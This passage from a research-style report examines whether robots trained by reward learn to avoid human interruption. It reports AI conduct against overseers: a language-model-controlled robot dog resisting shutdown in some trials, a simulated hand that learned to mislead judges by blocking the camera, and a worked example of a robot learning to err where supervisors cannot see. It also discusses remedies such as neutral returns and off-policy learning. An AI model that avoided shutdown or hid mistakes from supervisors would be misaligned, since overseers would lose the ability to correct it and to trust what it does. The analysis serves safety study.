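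A takeover can also enter training without affecting the return. In HG-DAgger, which Luo and colleagues used for comparison, a person takes control when the robot goes wrong, and the robot learns to copy what she did. The takeover counts as a demonstration and carries no penalty, so it creates no incentive to avoid her. But the robot's performance depends on her skill. With a very poor simulated expert, who scored about 20 on the walking task, HG-DAgger reached 12 and RLIF reached 103.

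### Fewer interventions as the purpose

Many roboticists would reply that a robot that learns to need fewer interventions is doing what they want. Kahn and colleagues point out that developers already measure progress by how far a robot travels before someone has to step in. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to copy the braking.

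Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, explain most fully how training can give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped. In their model, a human observer's annoyance builds up as the agent does things she dislikes, and she becomes more likely to end the run. Once she does, the agent earns nothing more. The agent has to work out what annoys her from when she ends runs. In a simulated driving game where she disliked the car collecting coins, an agent that learned this scored 8.7, while a standard agent that ignored the terminations scored 5.3. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination does not conflict with earning reward, because an agent that lasts longer earns more.

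Avoiding stops is right by the agent's own score, but whether it also suits the observer depends on why she stops the agent. A stop usually requires the robot to make a mistake and somebody to notice in time to act. A policy can reduce the number of stops by making either less likely.

Suppose the robot makes a mistake on 10% of its runs and the supervisor catches 80% of them. She stops 8% of the runs, and the mistake goes uncorrected on 2%. If the robot learns to make half as many mistakes, the stops fall to 4% and the uncorrected mistakes to 1%. If it instead learns to drive where she can catch only 40% of its mistakes, the stops also fall to 4%, but the uncorrected mistakes rise to 6%. If the reward depends only on the number of stops, the robot gets the same reward in both cases. The two results also look equally good to a developer who measures progress by distance between interventions.

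The reply is therefore sound for a setup like Wayve's, where the driver was always present and the policy could not affect what she noticed. It is much weaker for a robot that moves around a building where only some aisles are supervised. Penalties for collisions or for passing too close to people would favour genuine improvement, but only for mistakes that the robot's own sensors can detect.

### Remedies and what they cost

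Off-policy learning with correctly recorded actions is the remedy with the best theory behind it. Another is to make the return neutral at an interruption. As Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the idea in *Interruptibility*, the algorithm should update after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. If $v$ is the estimated value of corridor A, each stopped run then counts as $v$ instead of 0:

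$$v = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times v$$

The solution is $v = 10$, and the incentive to use B is gone.

A developer could treat a human stop like a time limit. Many training programs already estimate the value beyond a time limit instead of counting it as zero, so this would be easy to add to existing software. In *Formula RL* (2021), a simulated racing car reached a higher maximum reward when the algorithm made this estimate. That result concerns only the quality of driving and does not show how a policy would respond to a supervisor.

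A cruder version gives the robot a fixed reward for each stop. Riedl and Harrison explain that the size of this reward is hard to get right, because the robot still has an incentive to avoid the button if it is too small and is encouraged to seek interruptions if it is too large. They propose connecting an interrupted robot's learning software to a simulation in which it carries on working and earning reward, while a person moves the real machine. In their grid, the agent then left the button alone and earned the full 9,967 points. But the simulation has to match reality closely, because if the work were easier there, the robot could learn to get itself interrupted.

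In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) dropped the score and trained an agent on a reviewer's preferences between short clips of its behaviour. In Leike and colleagues' toy warehouse, none of 100 trained agents chose to press the button. However, the reviewer was a program that always judged correctly. A human reviewer would have to recognise that a robot taking corridor B was avoiding somebody, but a clip of it would look like an ordinary delivery. Learning from short clips also makes the agent short-sighted, which Frye and Feige address by gradually lengthening the clips.

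All the methods that make a robot indifferent to stops share a drawback, which corridor C illustrates. With a neutral return, the corridor's value is $v = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times v$, so again $v = 10$, although half of the runs would end in a collision without the supervisor. The robot will therefore keep driving towards the forklift and rely on the supervisor to stop it. The walking results for HG-DAgger and RLIF suggest how much worse a robot can perform when it doesn't treat interventions as a sign of failure, at least when the person who takes over is not very good at the task.

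Off-policy learning has a related weakness. A robot that ignores imposed actions when it learns can also fail to allow for its own unreliability. In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, an agent can drink whisky for 5 points, after which it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach gold worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route to the gold as if it could still follow that route after drinking. A variant with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the whisky.

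Orseau and Armstrong add that indifference is the wrong goal for planned interruptions. A robot that shuts down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night should take the shutdown into account so that it can finish what it is doing or put down its load beforehand.

Wayve's "undo" command suggests a compromise. A supervisor could record why she stopped the robot, and the training program could use a neutral return when the reason had nothing to do with its driving, such as a delivery blocking the aisle or the end of a shift. Stops for bad driving would still count against the robot. It would still learn most of what the stops teach, but it would also keep an incentive to drive badly where she can't see. To remove that incentive, developers would have to penalise bad driving itself, at the same rate whether or not anyone stopped the robot. They would then need to detect bad driving when the supervisor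 isn't there, and she may be in the aisle because the sensors can't detect it.

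## Self-protective behaviour in trained robots

The two corridors are hypothetical, but researchers have trained many real robots that protect themselves from falls, blows and overloaded motors. In most published cases the designers rewarded the protection directly, while in others it came from training for balance. Robots that have learned to protect themselves from human interruptions are much rarer.

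### Rewards for staying upright

Designers of walking robots often give the policy a small reward for every time step on which the robot has not fallen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, used such a reward to train a policy for the Go1, a small four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. At each time step, the policy could earn up to 1 point for matching the commanded speed, up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate, and 0.5 for not having fallen. It lost points when the robot's body hit something or tilted, when its motors worked hard, and when a joint came close to its limit. Training ran thousands of simulated robots at once for about an hour. The policy then ran on a real Go1, which walked with an 8.5 kg load.

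A survival reward also prevents a policy from learning to fall immediately. Early in training, a policy walks so badly that its penalties can exceed its rewards, and falling at once would then give the highest total. Wang and colleagues also prevent this by setting any negative total for a step to zero.

A robot can learn to stay upright without a survival reward. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to cross rough ground and climb stairs in less than 20 minutes, and the policy worked on the real machine. Their reward has nine terms. Two reward the robot for following commands, and most of the others penalise rough or wasteful movement. None rewards survival, but an attempt ends if the robot's main body hits anything, so the robot forfeits any later reward. With a discount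 factor of 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, that loss is equivalent to about two seconds' worth of reward.

ANYmal therefore has a strong incentive to stay upright, so that it can keep earning reward for following commands. This is instrumental self-protection on a real robot, although staying upright is also partly rewarded directly, because the reward penalises the sudden rotation that occurs in a fall. Training without the rule that ends an attempt after a fall would show how much each incentive contributes.

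### Learning to fall

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Unitree's G1 humanoid to limit the damage from falls it cannot avoid. While the robot walks under its usual policy, a small network monitors its tilt and joint movements. If the network predicts an unavoidable fall, a separate falling policy takes over.

The falling policy's reward penalises impacts, heavy loads on the joints and torques above the motors' ratings. It penalises impacts on fragile parts more, with weights of 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. To collect realistic falls, Meng and colleagues disturbed a simulated walking robot with pushes, trips, sensor noise and delays. They then trained the falling policy from the resulting states for 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, at a time.

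In simulation, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons (N), 68% below the 4,036 N for a robot that kept trying to walk. Contact with protected parts such as the head and hands dropped from 99% to 0.7%. These reductions come from the simulated tests, although the paper's abstract presents them as validated on a real G1.

On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) 22% lower than when the robot's joints only damped the fall. The reduction in simulation was 18% against the same baseline, so the hardware result supports the simulation on impulse, but it does not confirm the much larger reductions in force.

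Other researchers have extended the approach. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a padded humanoid learned to land on its padding and fell repeatedly without structural damage. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way of falling, so the robot was trained to imitate example motions. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) uses a single policy to avoid falls, soften those that happen and get up again. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so the robot can adapt to the terrain.

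SafeFall protects the robot, but its reward has no term for bystanders. The falling policy gets no camera input, so it cannot aim a fall away from someone. The G1 learned to twist its upper body and throw out its arms to brace itself, and these movements could hit a person nearby.

### Dodging and reflexes

In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to dodge balls. Their reward function estimates how much each part of the body is at risk from an approaching ball. It rewards the robot for moving the parts at risk away from the ball's predicted path and for steadying itself once the ball has passed, and penalises it when the ball gets close. The researchers tested the trained policy on a real robot, the PM01 from the Chinese company EngineAI, by throwing 30 balls at it at 3 to 10 m/s. The robot dodged 22 balls, six hit it, and it fell over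 twice. It relied on a motion capture system in the room to locate the ball.

Tian, An and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision*, replaced the motion capture system with a camera on a G1's torso. The reward penalises contact with the ball and favours staying away from it. In a test of over 15 throws, the real robot dodged more than 85%. In simulation, it dodged almost every ball thrown from 5 m away at 6 m/s, but only 33–41% of those thrown from 2.5 m away at 10 m/s, which left it about a quarter of a second to react.

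Tian and colleagues trained their detector to recognise only a ball, so their robot should not dodge a hand reaching for its stop button. The PM01's policy receives only an object's position, so if the tracking system supplied the position of a hand, the policy would have no direct way to distinguish it from a ball.

The reward would not distinguish them either. Zhang and colleagues calculate the predicted threat $S$ to a body part as

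$$S = 1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a}{2}\right)^2\right], \qquad a=\frac{2\delta}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until the object comes closest, $\delta$ is how much farther away the body part must be by then to keep a safety margin of half a metre, and $a$ is the acceleration this requires in m/s². Suppose a hand 1 m from the torso moves straight towards it at 1 m/s. The formula treats both as spheres, and if their radii total 0.25 m, $\delta$ is 0.75 m, $a$ is 1.5 and the threat is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, the robot would have earned reward for moving away from this hand. But the balls it trained with flew at 2 m/s or more, so its response to a slow hand is unknown.

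Some robots are programmed, rather than trained, to withdraw from harmful contact. In 2016 the engineers Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin demonstrated a robot arm with a touch-sensitive fingertip and a controller that graded contacts by severity. The arm drew back gently from a light contact and faster from a stronger one. After the most severe contacts, it stopped resisting movement. These hand-designed reflexes may also help a person trapped against the arm, since pulling back or giving way reduces the force on both the person and the arm.

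### Random pushes and restraining hands

Rudin and colleagues pushed their simulated robots every 10 seconds, changing each robot's speed by up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s sideways. Training has since become rougher. The strongest setting in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) pushed the humanoids every one to three seconds.

A robot trained like ANYmal might also brace against a technician, partly because of the inputs its policy uses. ANYmal's policy inputs include the robot's speed and tilt, the positions and speeds of its joints, its previous action and the height of the ground around it. The policy has no input from touch sensors and no way to recognise people, so it receives both a shove and a grip as unexpected movement.

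The reward favours resisting both. Rudin and colleagues score how well the robot matches its commanded speed with

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|v^*-v|^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ the actual one. This is 1 for a perfect match. If the command is to stand still and someone pulls the robot along at 0.5 m/s, it falls to $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The robot loses almost two-thirds of this reward for as long as the pull succeeds, so a policy that braces itself earns more than one that yields.

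A grip lasts longer than a shove, so a policy with some memory could learn to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues came close to this with the Go1. They subjected simulated robots to occasional shoves and to steady 11-second forces of up to 70 N. A network estimates the force on the robot from the last 0.18 seconds of its movements, with a typical error of 1.4 to 2.8 N in simulation, but it does not distinguish a load from a person.

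The Go1's response to the estimated force depends on how the operator has set up the robot. When it is set up to be led on a leash, the software turns a horizontal pull of more than 10 N into a walking command, and a forward pull of 20 N makes the robot walk at about 1 m/s. When it is set up to carry a load, the policy uses the same estimate to keep the robot balanced while it follows commands from another source. If a technician grabs the robot in the load-carrying setup, the policy will probably respond to her pull as it would to a load and try to keep following those commands.

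Measurements on two humanoids support part of this reasoning. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* that random forces in training often bias policies towards resisting people, because the reward favours stability. They trained a policy for the Booster T1, an adult-sized humanoid, with an extra reward for moving in the direction of a pull. A person could then move the real robot with about 10 N. With a baseline policy trained without this reward, it took more than 25 N, and often more than the 30 N their instrument could measure. Training included random pushes for both policies, so the comparison shows that a reward for yielding works, but not that the pushes caused the resistance.

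Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *GentleHumanoid*. They pushed the wrist of a standing G1 with a handheld force gauge. The force peaked at 51 N with a policy trained against forces of up to 30 N on its hands, and at 25 N with one trained without them. With a third policy, trained to yield and set to a limit of 10 N, the force stayed around that limit. In a simulated hug from which someone tried to break free, however, the robot's hand pressed harder with the policy trained without forces (more than 20 N) than with the one trained against them (a little over 13 N).

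Random pushes therefore cannot fully explain a robot's stiffness. *SoftMimic* (2025) attributes it to the common practice of rewarding a robot for copying a movement exactly, which teaches the policy to correct every deviation forcefully. The motor controllers may contribute too. Many policies output a target position for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. *SATA* (2025) reports that four-legged robots with position-based controllers are very stiff, and that a person can hardly displace them without making them step.

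Nobody appears to have published measurements of the forces on a person who is trying to hold one of these robots still. The gauges measured how hard it was to move a robot, and Lu and colleagues used a mannequin to measure the forces of a hug. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) estimated the forces between older people and a humanoid from its joint torques, but the robot was guiding people who were not trying to hold it still. The claim that a robot trained against pushes would resist a technician's grip is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, and the size of the force is unknown.

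The robot might also fall on her. In simulation, Leng and colleagues hit their humanoid with one-second pushes from random directions. Under the baseline policy, the robot stayed upright in every trial at 30 N, in 45% of trials at 40 N and in none at 50 N. Under the new policy, with the preference set fully towards yielding, it stayed upright in every trial at 40 N and in half at 50 N. Yielding did not make the robot less stable, so developers need not make a robot resist people to keep it balanced.

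*CHIP* (2025) describes learning to resist forces and learning to comply with them as separate lines of research. Developers can also reward gentle contact with a simulated person. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), the simulated partner has a solid body, and the robot earns reward for keeping its contact forces within a comfortable range.

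### The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

A policy can also learn to exploit gaps in its sensor coverage. The best-known example is a 2018 anecdote from a Twitter user called Custard Smingleton, who described connecting a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, rewarding speed and penalising hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba reportedly learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back.

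The evidence is weak. The post is a few sentences long and does not give the algorithm, the number of runs or any measurements, so nobody could repeat the experiment from it. The story is plausible because driving backwards would earn a high score under that reward, but that does not show it happened. Even if it did, the vacuum cleaner was avoiding the penalty for collisions rather than protecting itself, since it could still reverse into the furniture.

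A better documented case is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI described in 2017. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its progress from short video clips. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The hand could learn this behaviour without understanding that it was misleading anyone, because training favoured whatever the judges approved.

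A warehouse robot could do something similar if it were penalised for approaching people only when a scanner at its front detected them. It might learn to pass close to people on a side the scanner does not cover, which would reduce its penalties but increase the danger.

### Robots steered by language models

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a laboratory demonstration in which a robot dog controlled by a language model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With 3 positive results in only 10 physical trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 60%, so these trials neither confirm nor contradict the simulated rate.

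Ambiguous instructions may explain much of this kind of behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier, software-only test by Palisade. A language model had to complete a set of maths problems but was told partway through that it was about to be shut down. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind ran its version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. When researchers instructed the model in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they also made clear that allowing a shutdown took priority over the maths problems, it complied in every run, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished its task. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run too.

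A commenter on the post objected that the ambiguity does not rule out instrumental reasoning. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory predicts, and its obedience to a clear instruction may only show that it gives the instruction more weight. One reply distinguished between a model that avoids a shutdown to finish its current task and one that has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself through training. The narrower explanation is enough to account for the results, though they do not exclude a general tendency.

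The robot dog's instructions could conflict in the same way, because it also had a task that a shutdown would interrupt. Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind got a similar result with Palisade's instructions in the software test, but its own wording eliminated the resistance. Better wording might therefore work on the robot too, but Google DeepMind did not test the robot. Operators are also unlikely to foresee every conflict between a robot's task and a request to stop.

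### Which cases are instrumental

ANYmal's balance is the clearest case of instrumental self-protection on real hardware, and its recovery from random pushes is another. The Go1's balance is both instrumental and rewarded, because Wang and colleagues added a survival reward to the rewards for following commands.

SafeFall learned to protect the robot only because it was rewarded for doing so. Each practice fall lasts a fixed 40 steps and the policy has no other task, so keeping the robot intact earns no later reward. The dodging humanoids are in the same category, because their designers rewarded them for avoiding the ball. The arm with reflexes did not learn its self-protection, and the vacuum cleaner and the simulated hand did not protect themselves.

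A robot trained in simulation to withstand pushes might resist a technician's grip. This behaviour would be defensive but not instrumental, because breaking free from a person never earned a robot more reward in the simulation.

It is unclear whether the robot dog's resistance to shutdown was learned self-protection. Resisting would have kept the robot running, and no engineer programmed it to resist. But the language model controlling it may have inferred from its instructions that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task. The demonstration does not show that training had rewarded the model for staying on.

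Wayve's small electric car is the closest real example involving human interruption. Its lane-keeping meets the definition and makes takeovers less likely, but it is also what the developers wanted. None of these robots learned through reward to keep away from a supervisor or put its stop button out of reach.

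## What incidents in the field show

Outside the laboratory, robots have hit people, driven off after collisions and thrashed about beside their handlers. Journalists often describe the robots as frightened or fleeing. News reports usually leave out the facts an investigator would need to determine whether a robot had learned to protect itself.

### What a record would have to contain

Suppose the warehouse supervisor walks up to a robot to press its emergency stop. The robot drives off, and she trips while following it. In her accident report, she describes a robot that moved away when she tried to stop it. Before concluding that the robot had learned to do this because stops cost it deliveries, an investigator would need to know:

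- who or what was in control (the robot's own software, a remote operator, a fixed script or the fleet-management program)
- whether a learned policy chose the movement, and which version of the policy it was
- what the developers rewarded in training, and what an interruption cost the policy there
- what the sensors detected, what the policy commanded and what the safety controller did, from logs that share a clock
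- what the robot does in matching situations where nobody is about to stop it

The shared clock makes it possible to check whether the robot pulled away before its sensors detected the supervisor. If it did, she can't have been the reason. Video can't show what objective the robot was trained on.

Matching situations are the hardest evidence to get from the field. If the robot also drives off when a colleague walks up with a box, it keeps its distance from everyone, not just the supervisor. A fleet's logs may contain hundreds of such encounters, but nobody controlled the conditions. For example, the supervisor may work only the busiest shifts, when the robots take different routes anyway. The investigator would have to compare runs with similar traffic, loads and battery levels or, better, rerun the same version of the policy on the same floor.

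Investigators need much less evidence to rule out learned self-protection than to confirm it. If the logs show that a remote operator drove the robot away, investigators don't need to examine the reward function.

### The humanoid on the crane

In 2025 a Unitree H1, a 1.8 m tall humanoid, began swinging its arms and legs violently while it hung from a crane. It launched boxes across the room before the crane crashed down, according to Dynamic Business. One of its handlers, Cix Liv, posted a video of the incident and wrote that the robot had "completely lost his mind". He later blamed human error, explaining that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (VnExpress, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

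That is plausible because a walking policy corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. In the air the correction has no effect, so the tilt remains and the policy may command a bigger correction. Dynamic Business suggests a feedback loop of this kind, but this is the outlet's own inference from Liv's remark. To establish the cause, someone would need to run a fairly simple experiment in which they hang the robot up again with the same policy running, see whether it thrashes, and repeat the test with its feet on the floor. The published accounts contain no report of such a test, no logs, and no description of the policy's training.

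Keeping balance can be instrumental self-protection, as it was for ANYmal, and training for push recovery teaches a policy to correct disturbances forcefully. If Liv is right, the thrashing might therefore be learned self-protection in a situation that training never covered. But the robot would have been reacting to the missing floor, and would presumably have done the same in an empty room. Nothing in Liv's account suggests that it was resisting the crane or the people around it. Such a robot still endangers people nearby, since the H1 weighs 47 kg and its joints can produce up to 360 newton-metres of torque, according to New Atlas.

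VnExpress mentions a separate incident in May 2025, when another H1 thrashed on a crane in a Chinese factory. New Atlas reported that a technical explanation was circulating but that Unitree had not confirmed it. The cause is even less certain than in the other H1 incident, for which the published account includes a statement from someone who was operating the robot.

*Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* ("Robot kicked a child during a show"; Kowal, 2026) describes a humanoid that accidentally kicked a child at a martial arts display in China. The case is known mainly from a video, which can't show what was controlling the leg.

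### Two Cruise cars in San Francisco

Two incidents with driverless cars are much better documented. They show how a manoeuvre designed for safety can look like an escape, or injure someone. Road vehicles follow their own safety standards, such as ISO 26262, so these incidents are not evidence of how well robot certification works.

On 1 April 2022, a police officer in San Francisco approached a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, because its headlights were off. He tried the driver's door, found it locked and walked back towards his own car. The Cruise car then drove off. *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police* (Crowe, 2022) reports that it pulled over less than ten seconds later and flashed its hazard lights. *Self-driving robotaxi caught on video speeding away from San Francisco police* (Marioni, 2022) also covers the event. The AI Incident Database, which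 collects such cases from press reports, lists it as *Incident 175* and describes the car as having "Allegedly Bolted off from Police".

Cruise told Crowe in an email that its staff had directed the car to pull over across the intersection once the officer was clear of it. If so, a person decided on the apparent escape. A human error had also left the headlights off. This account comes from Cruise alone, without published logs, but the short drive and the hazard lights are consistent with it. Cruise had earlier said on Twitter that the car yielded to the police and then pulled over at the nearest safe location "as intended", which readers could easily take to mean that the car chose to move. *Driverless car is pulled over by cops, but then it drives away* (Wegner, 2022) reports that the police issued no citation.

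The other incident was far more serious. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. These are the main events, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

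| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands steering and braking. |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h. Its software wrongly registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her. |
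| within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it slows down. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop, having dragged her about 6 m. |

The Cruise car hit a woman, paused and drove on. Its logs point to software errors as the cause. The software had misjudged where she was, which part of the car had hit her and, as Carrier Management (2024) reported, the car's own position. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some collisions to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which in practice means a stable stop. The errors led the car to keep driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

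The timeline also suggests that the car was not evading an attempt to stop it. The remote staff connected only after the car had begun to move, so nobody was trying to stop it when it pulled over. The woman's body then resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin. The car slowed to a halt in response, whereas a car with defensive behaviour would have pushed harder. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

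Machine learning did play a part earlier, before the other driver hit the pedestrian. As she crossed the Cruise car's lane, a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which let the car more than double its speed. Koopman does not report how Cruise trained that component, but the training matters little for explaining the pullover, because the design and the faulty classification already do so.

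Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman attributes the harm partly to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the parts worked as built but the design could not handle the situation. A learned detour would also be a functional insufficiency.

Outsiders can't check all of this because Exponent's published analysis is partly redacted. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel represents both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. That is a good reason for caution about who knew what, but a weaker reason to doubt the speeds and times, several of which show the car performing badly.

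### Delivery robots in Tallinn and Arizona

In a case resembling the police stop, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. The robot left before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Andrei Novikov, a board member of the city's bus company, said it had driven away after the collision and that the police would investigate why (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*).

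Accounts of the departure differ. In InternetUA's *Робот спричинив ДТП і втік* (2026) ("Robot causes crash and flees"), the robot carries on as if nothing had happened. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, Starship says its telemetry shows that the robot pulled over at a safe place by the roadside and waited for some minutes. Starship and Novikov could both be right, since the robot may have waited for several minutes and still left before the police came.

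Starship says the robot ran the red light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals at that junction. This may explain why the robot entered the crossing but not why it left. Designers would have good reason to make a delivery robot move out of the roadway, and a remote operator could also have ordered it to. The register entry does not identify who or what was in control, and it links only to press reports. Starship could settle much of this by checking what its robots do after other collisions in a road, both when people approach and when nobody is near. If the robots always leave the road in the same way, there is little reason to suspect they have learned to avoid people.

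The allegation that sounds most like an attack comes from an Arizona woman who says a delivery robot hit her repeatedly and is suing the company (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). InternetUA identifies the company as Starship, gives the woman's age as 73, and reports her claim that the robot knocked her down and kept ramming her as she tried to get up. Cortright also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot hit him and plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company.

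No court has ruled on these claims. Even if the Arizona account is entirely accurate, several ordinary faults could explain what happened. The robot's sensors may have failed to recognise a person on the ground, its route planner may have kept retrying a blocked path, or a remote operator may have had a poor view. Alternatively, a learned policy may have earned more reward in training by pushing past obstacles. That would be closer to defensive behaviour, but only if she was blocking the robot's way. The lawsuit could be more useful than the news coverage, because her lawyers can demand the robot's logs.

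### Robots that people designed to back away

Some robots react to people in ways that look like fear because engineers wanted a protective response. In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann (2026) described it in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes it as designed to work safely close to people. Kneeling is therefore most likely meant to protect the person, and it leaves the robot easier to reach. A balancing robot can't simply cut its power when someone approaches, because it could fall.

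Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda programmed a service robot to display anger in three ways, which they called furious, quiet and scolding, to discourage children from blocking its path. Viewers in an online survey recognised all three as anger, and the researchers then tried them on children in a laboratory.

An earlier field study from the same group, published in 2015, is the best example of useful evasion. The researchers had put a robot in a shopping centre, where children persistently obstructed it, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. They built a statistical model of when such abuse occurs and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could estimate whether abuse was likely and leave before it began. In a trial in a real shopping centre, children abused the robot less when it used the model.

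This robot avoided people who tended to stop it because the researchers had chosen escape as a goal. Its evasion was not instrumental self-protection, since rewards for another task had not taught it to flee. To an observer, though, it could look just like a robot that had learned to avoid such people because being stopped had made it miss deliveries.

The study also shows why a blanket ban on evasive behaviour would be a mistake. Leaving early protects the robot and may keep a child from getting hurt by kicking a heavy machine. But the designers have to make sure the robot doesn't also flee from staff who walk up to switch it off.

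### How much the absence of cases shows

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of instrumental self-protection against a human interruption. The table lists what is publicly known about the five that most resembled one.

| Incident | In control | Training objective | Logs | Matching situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 on the crane, 2025 | A "full body policy", according to its handler | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
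| Cruise police stop, 2022 | Cruise staff directed the move, according to Cruise | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | The car's own software | Not reported | Detailed, with redactions | Not reported |
| Tallinn collision, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Starship cites telemetry | Not reported |
| Arizona lawsuit, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

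Confirming a case would require an entry in the last column, which is empty in every row. The sample is small and comes mostly from news coverage. It includes no warehouse robots and nothing from official injury databases, so it can't rule out such a case.

Those databases might not help much anyway. The form on which US employers record a work injury has questions about what the employee was doing, what happened, what the injury was and what object or substance directly harmed the employee, but none about control software. "Concrete floor" is one of the form's examples of a harmful object, and the form for the supervisor who tripped while following the robot could well list the floor. The Machine Record is devoted to robots, but its Tallinn entry gives only the date, place, company, model, type of incident and severity, plus a summary and links. The recording duty in the EU's Machinery Regulation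 would not supply the missing information for a policy that only chooses routes.

Companies may also leave details out of what they tell regulators. Cruise's early communication with some regulators covered the collision but omitted the dragging, according to Fortune (2024). In its statement on the outside reviews, Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly over this omission. Koopman adds that the remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. This happened after a severe injury on a public street with cameras running, and people have much less reason to report a robot that takes a longer aisle.

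A rough calculation shows how little a count of zero can mean. Suppose that 10% of robots with a learned habit of avoiding interruptions cause an incident that someone reports, that investigators obtain the software logs in 10% of those incidents, and that they compare matching situations in 10% of those investigations. The chance $q$ that any one case ends up confirmed is then 0.001. If there are $N$ such robots and their cases are independent, the chance of seeing no confirmed case is

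$$(1-q)^N$$

With 500 such robots, the chance of seeing no incidents is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. The percentages are invented, but the true ones could easily be lower, since a robot can avoid a supervisor without causing an incident. If $q$ were 0.01, that chance would fall below 1%, and the absence of incidents would be strong evidence.

The absence of cases is therefore more informative about some behaviours than others. A robot that fought off people who tried to stop it would injure some of them, and the coverage of the H1 and of Tallinn suggests that reporters would quickly cover it. There are also more robots now. Counterpoint Research put humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026 at over 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth. If violent resistance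 to being stopped were common among these robots, some clear reports would probably have emerged by now. However, shipment figures don't measure hours of operation, and many of the robots may have spent little time near people who needed to stop them.

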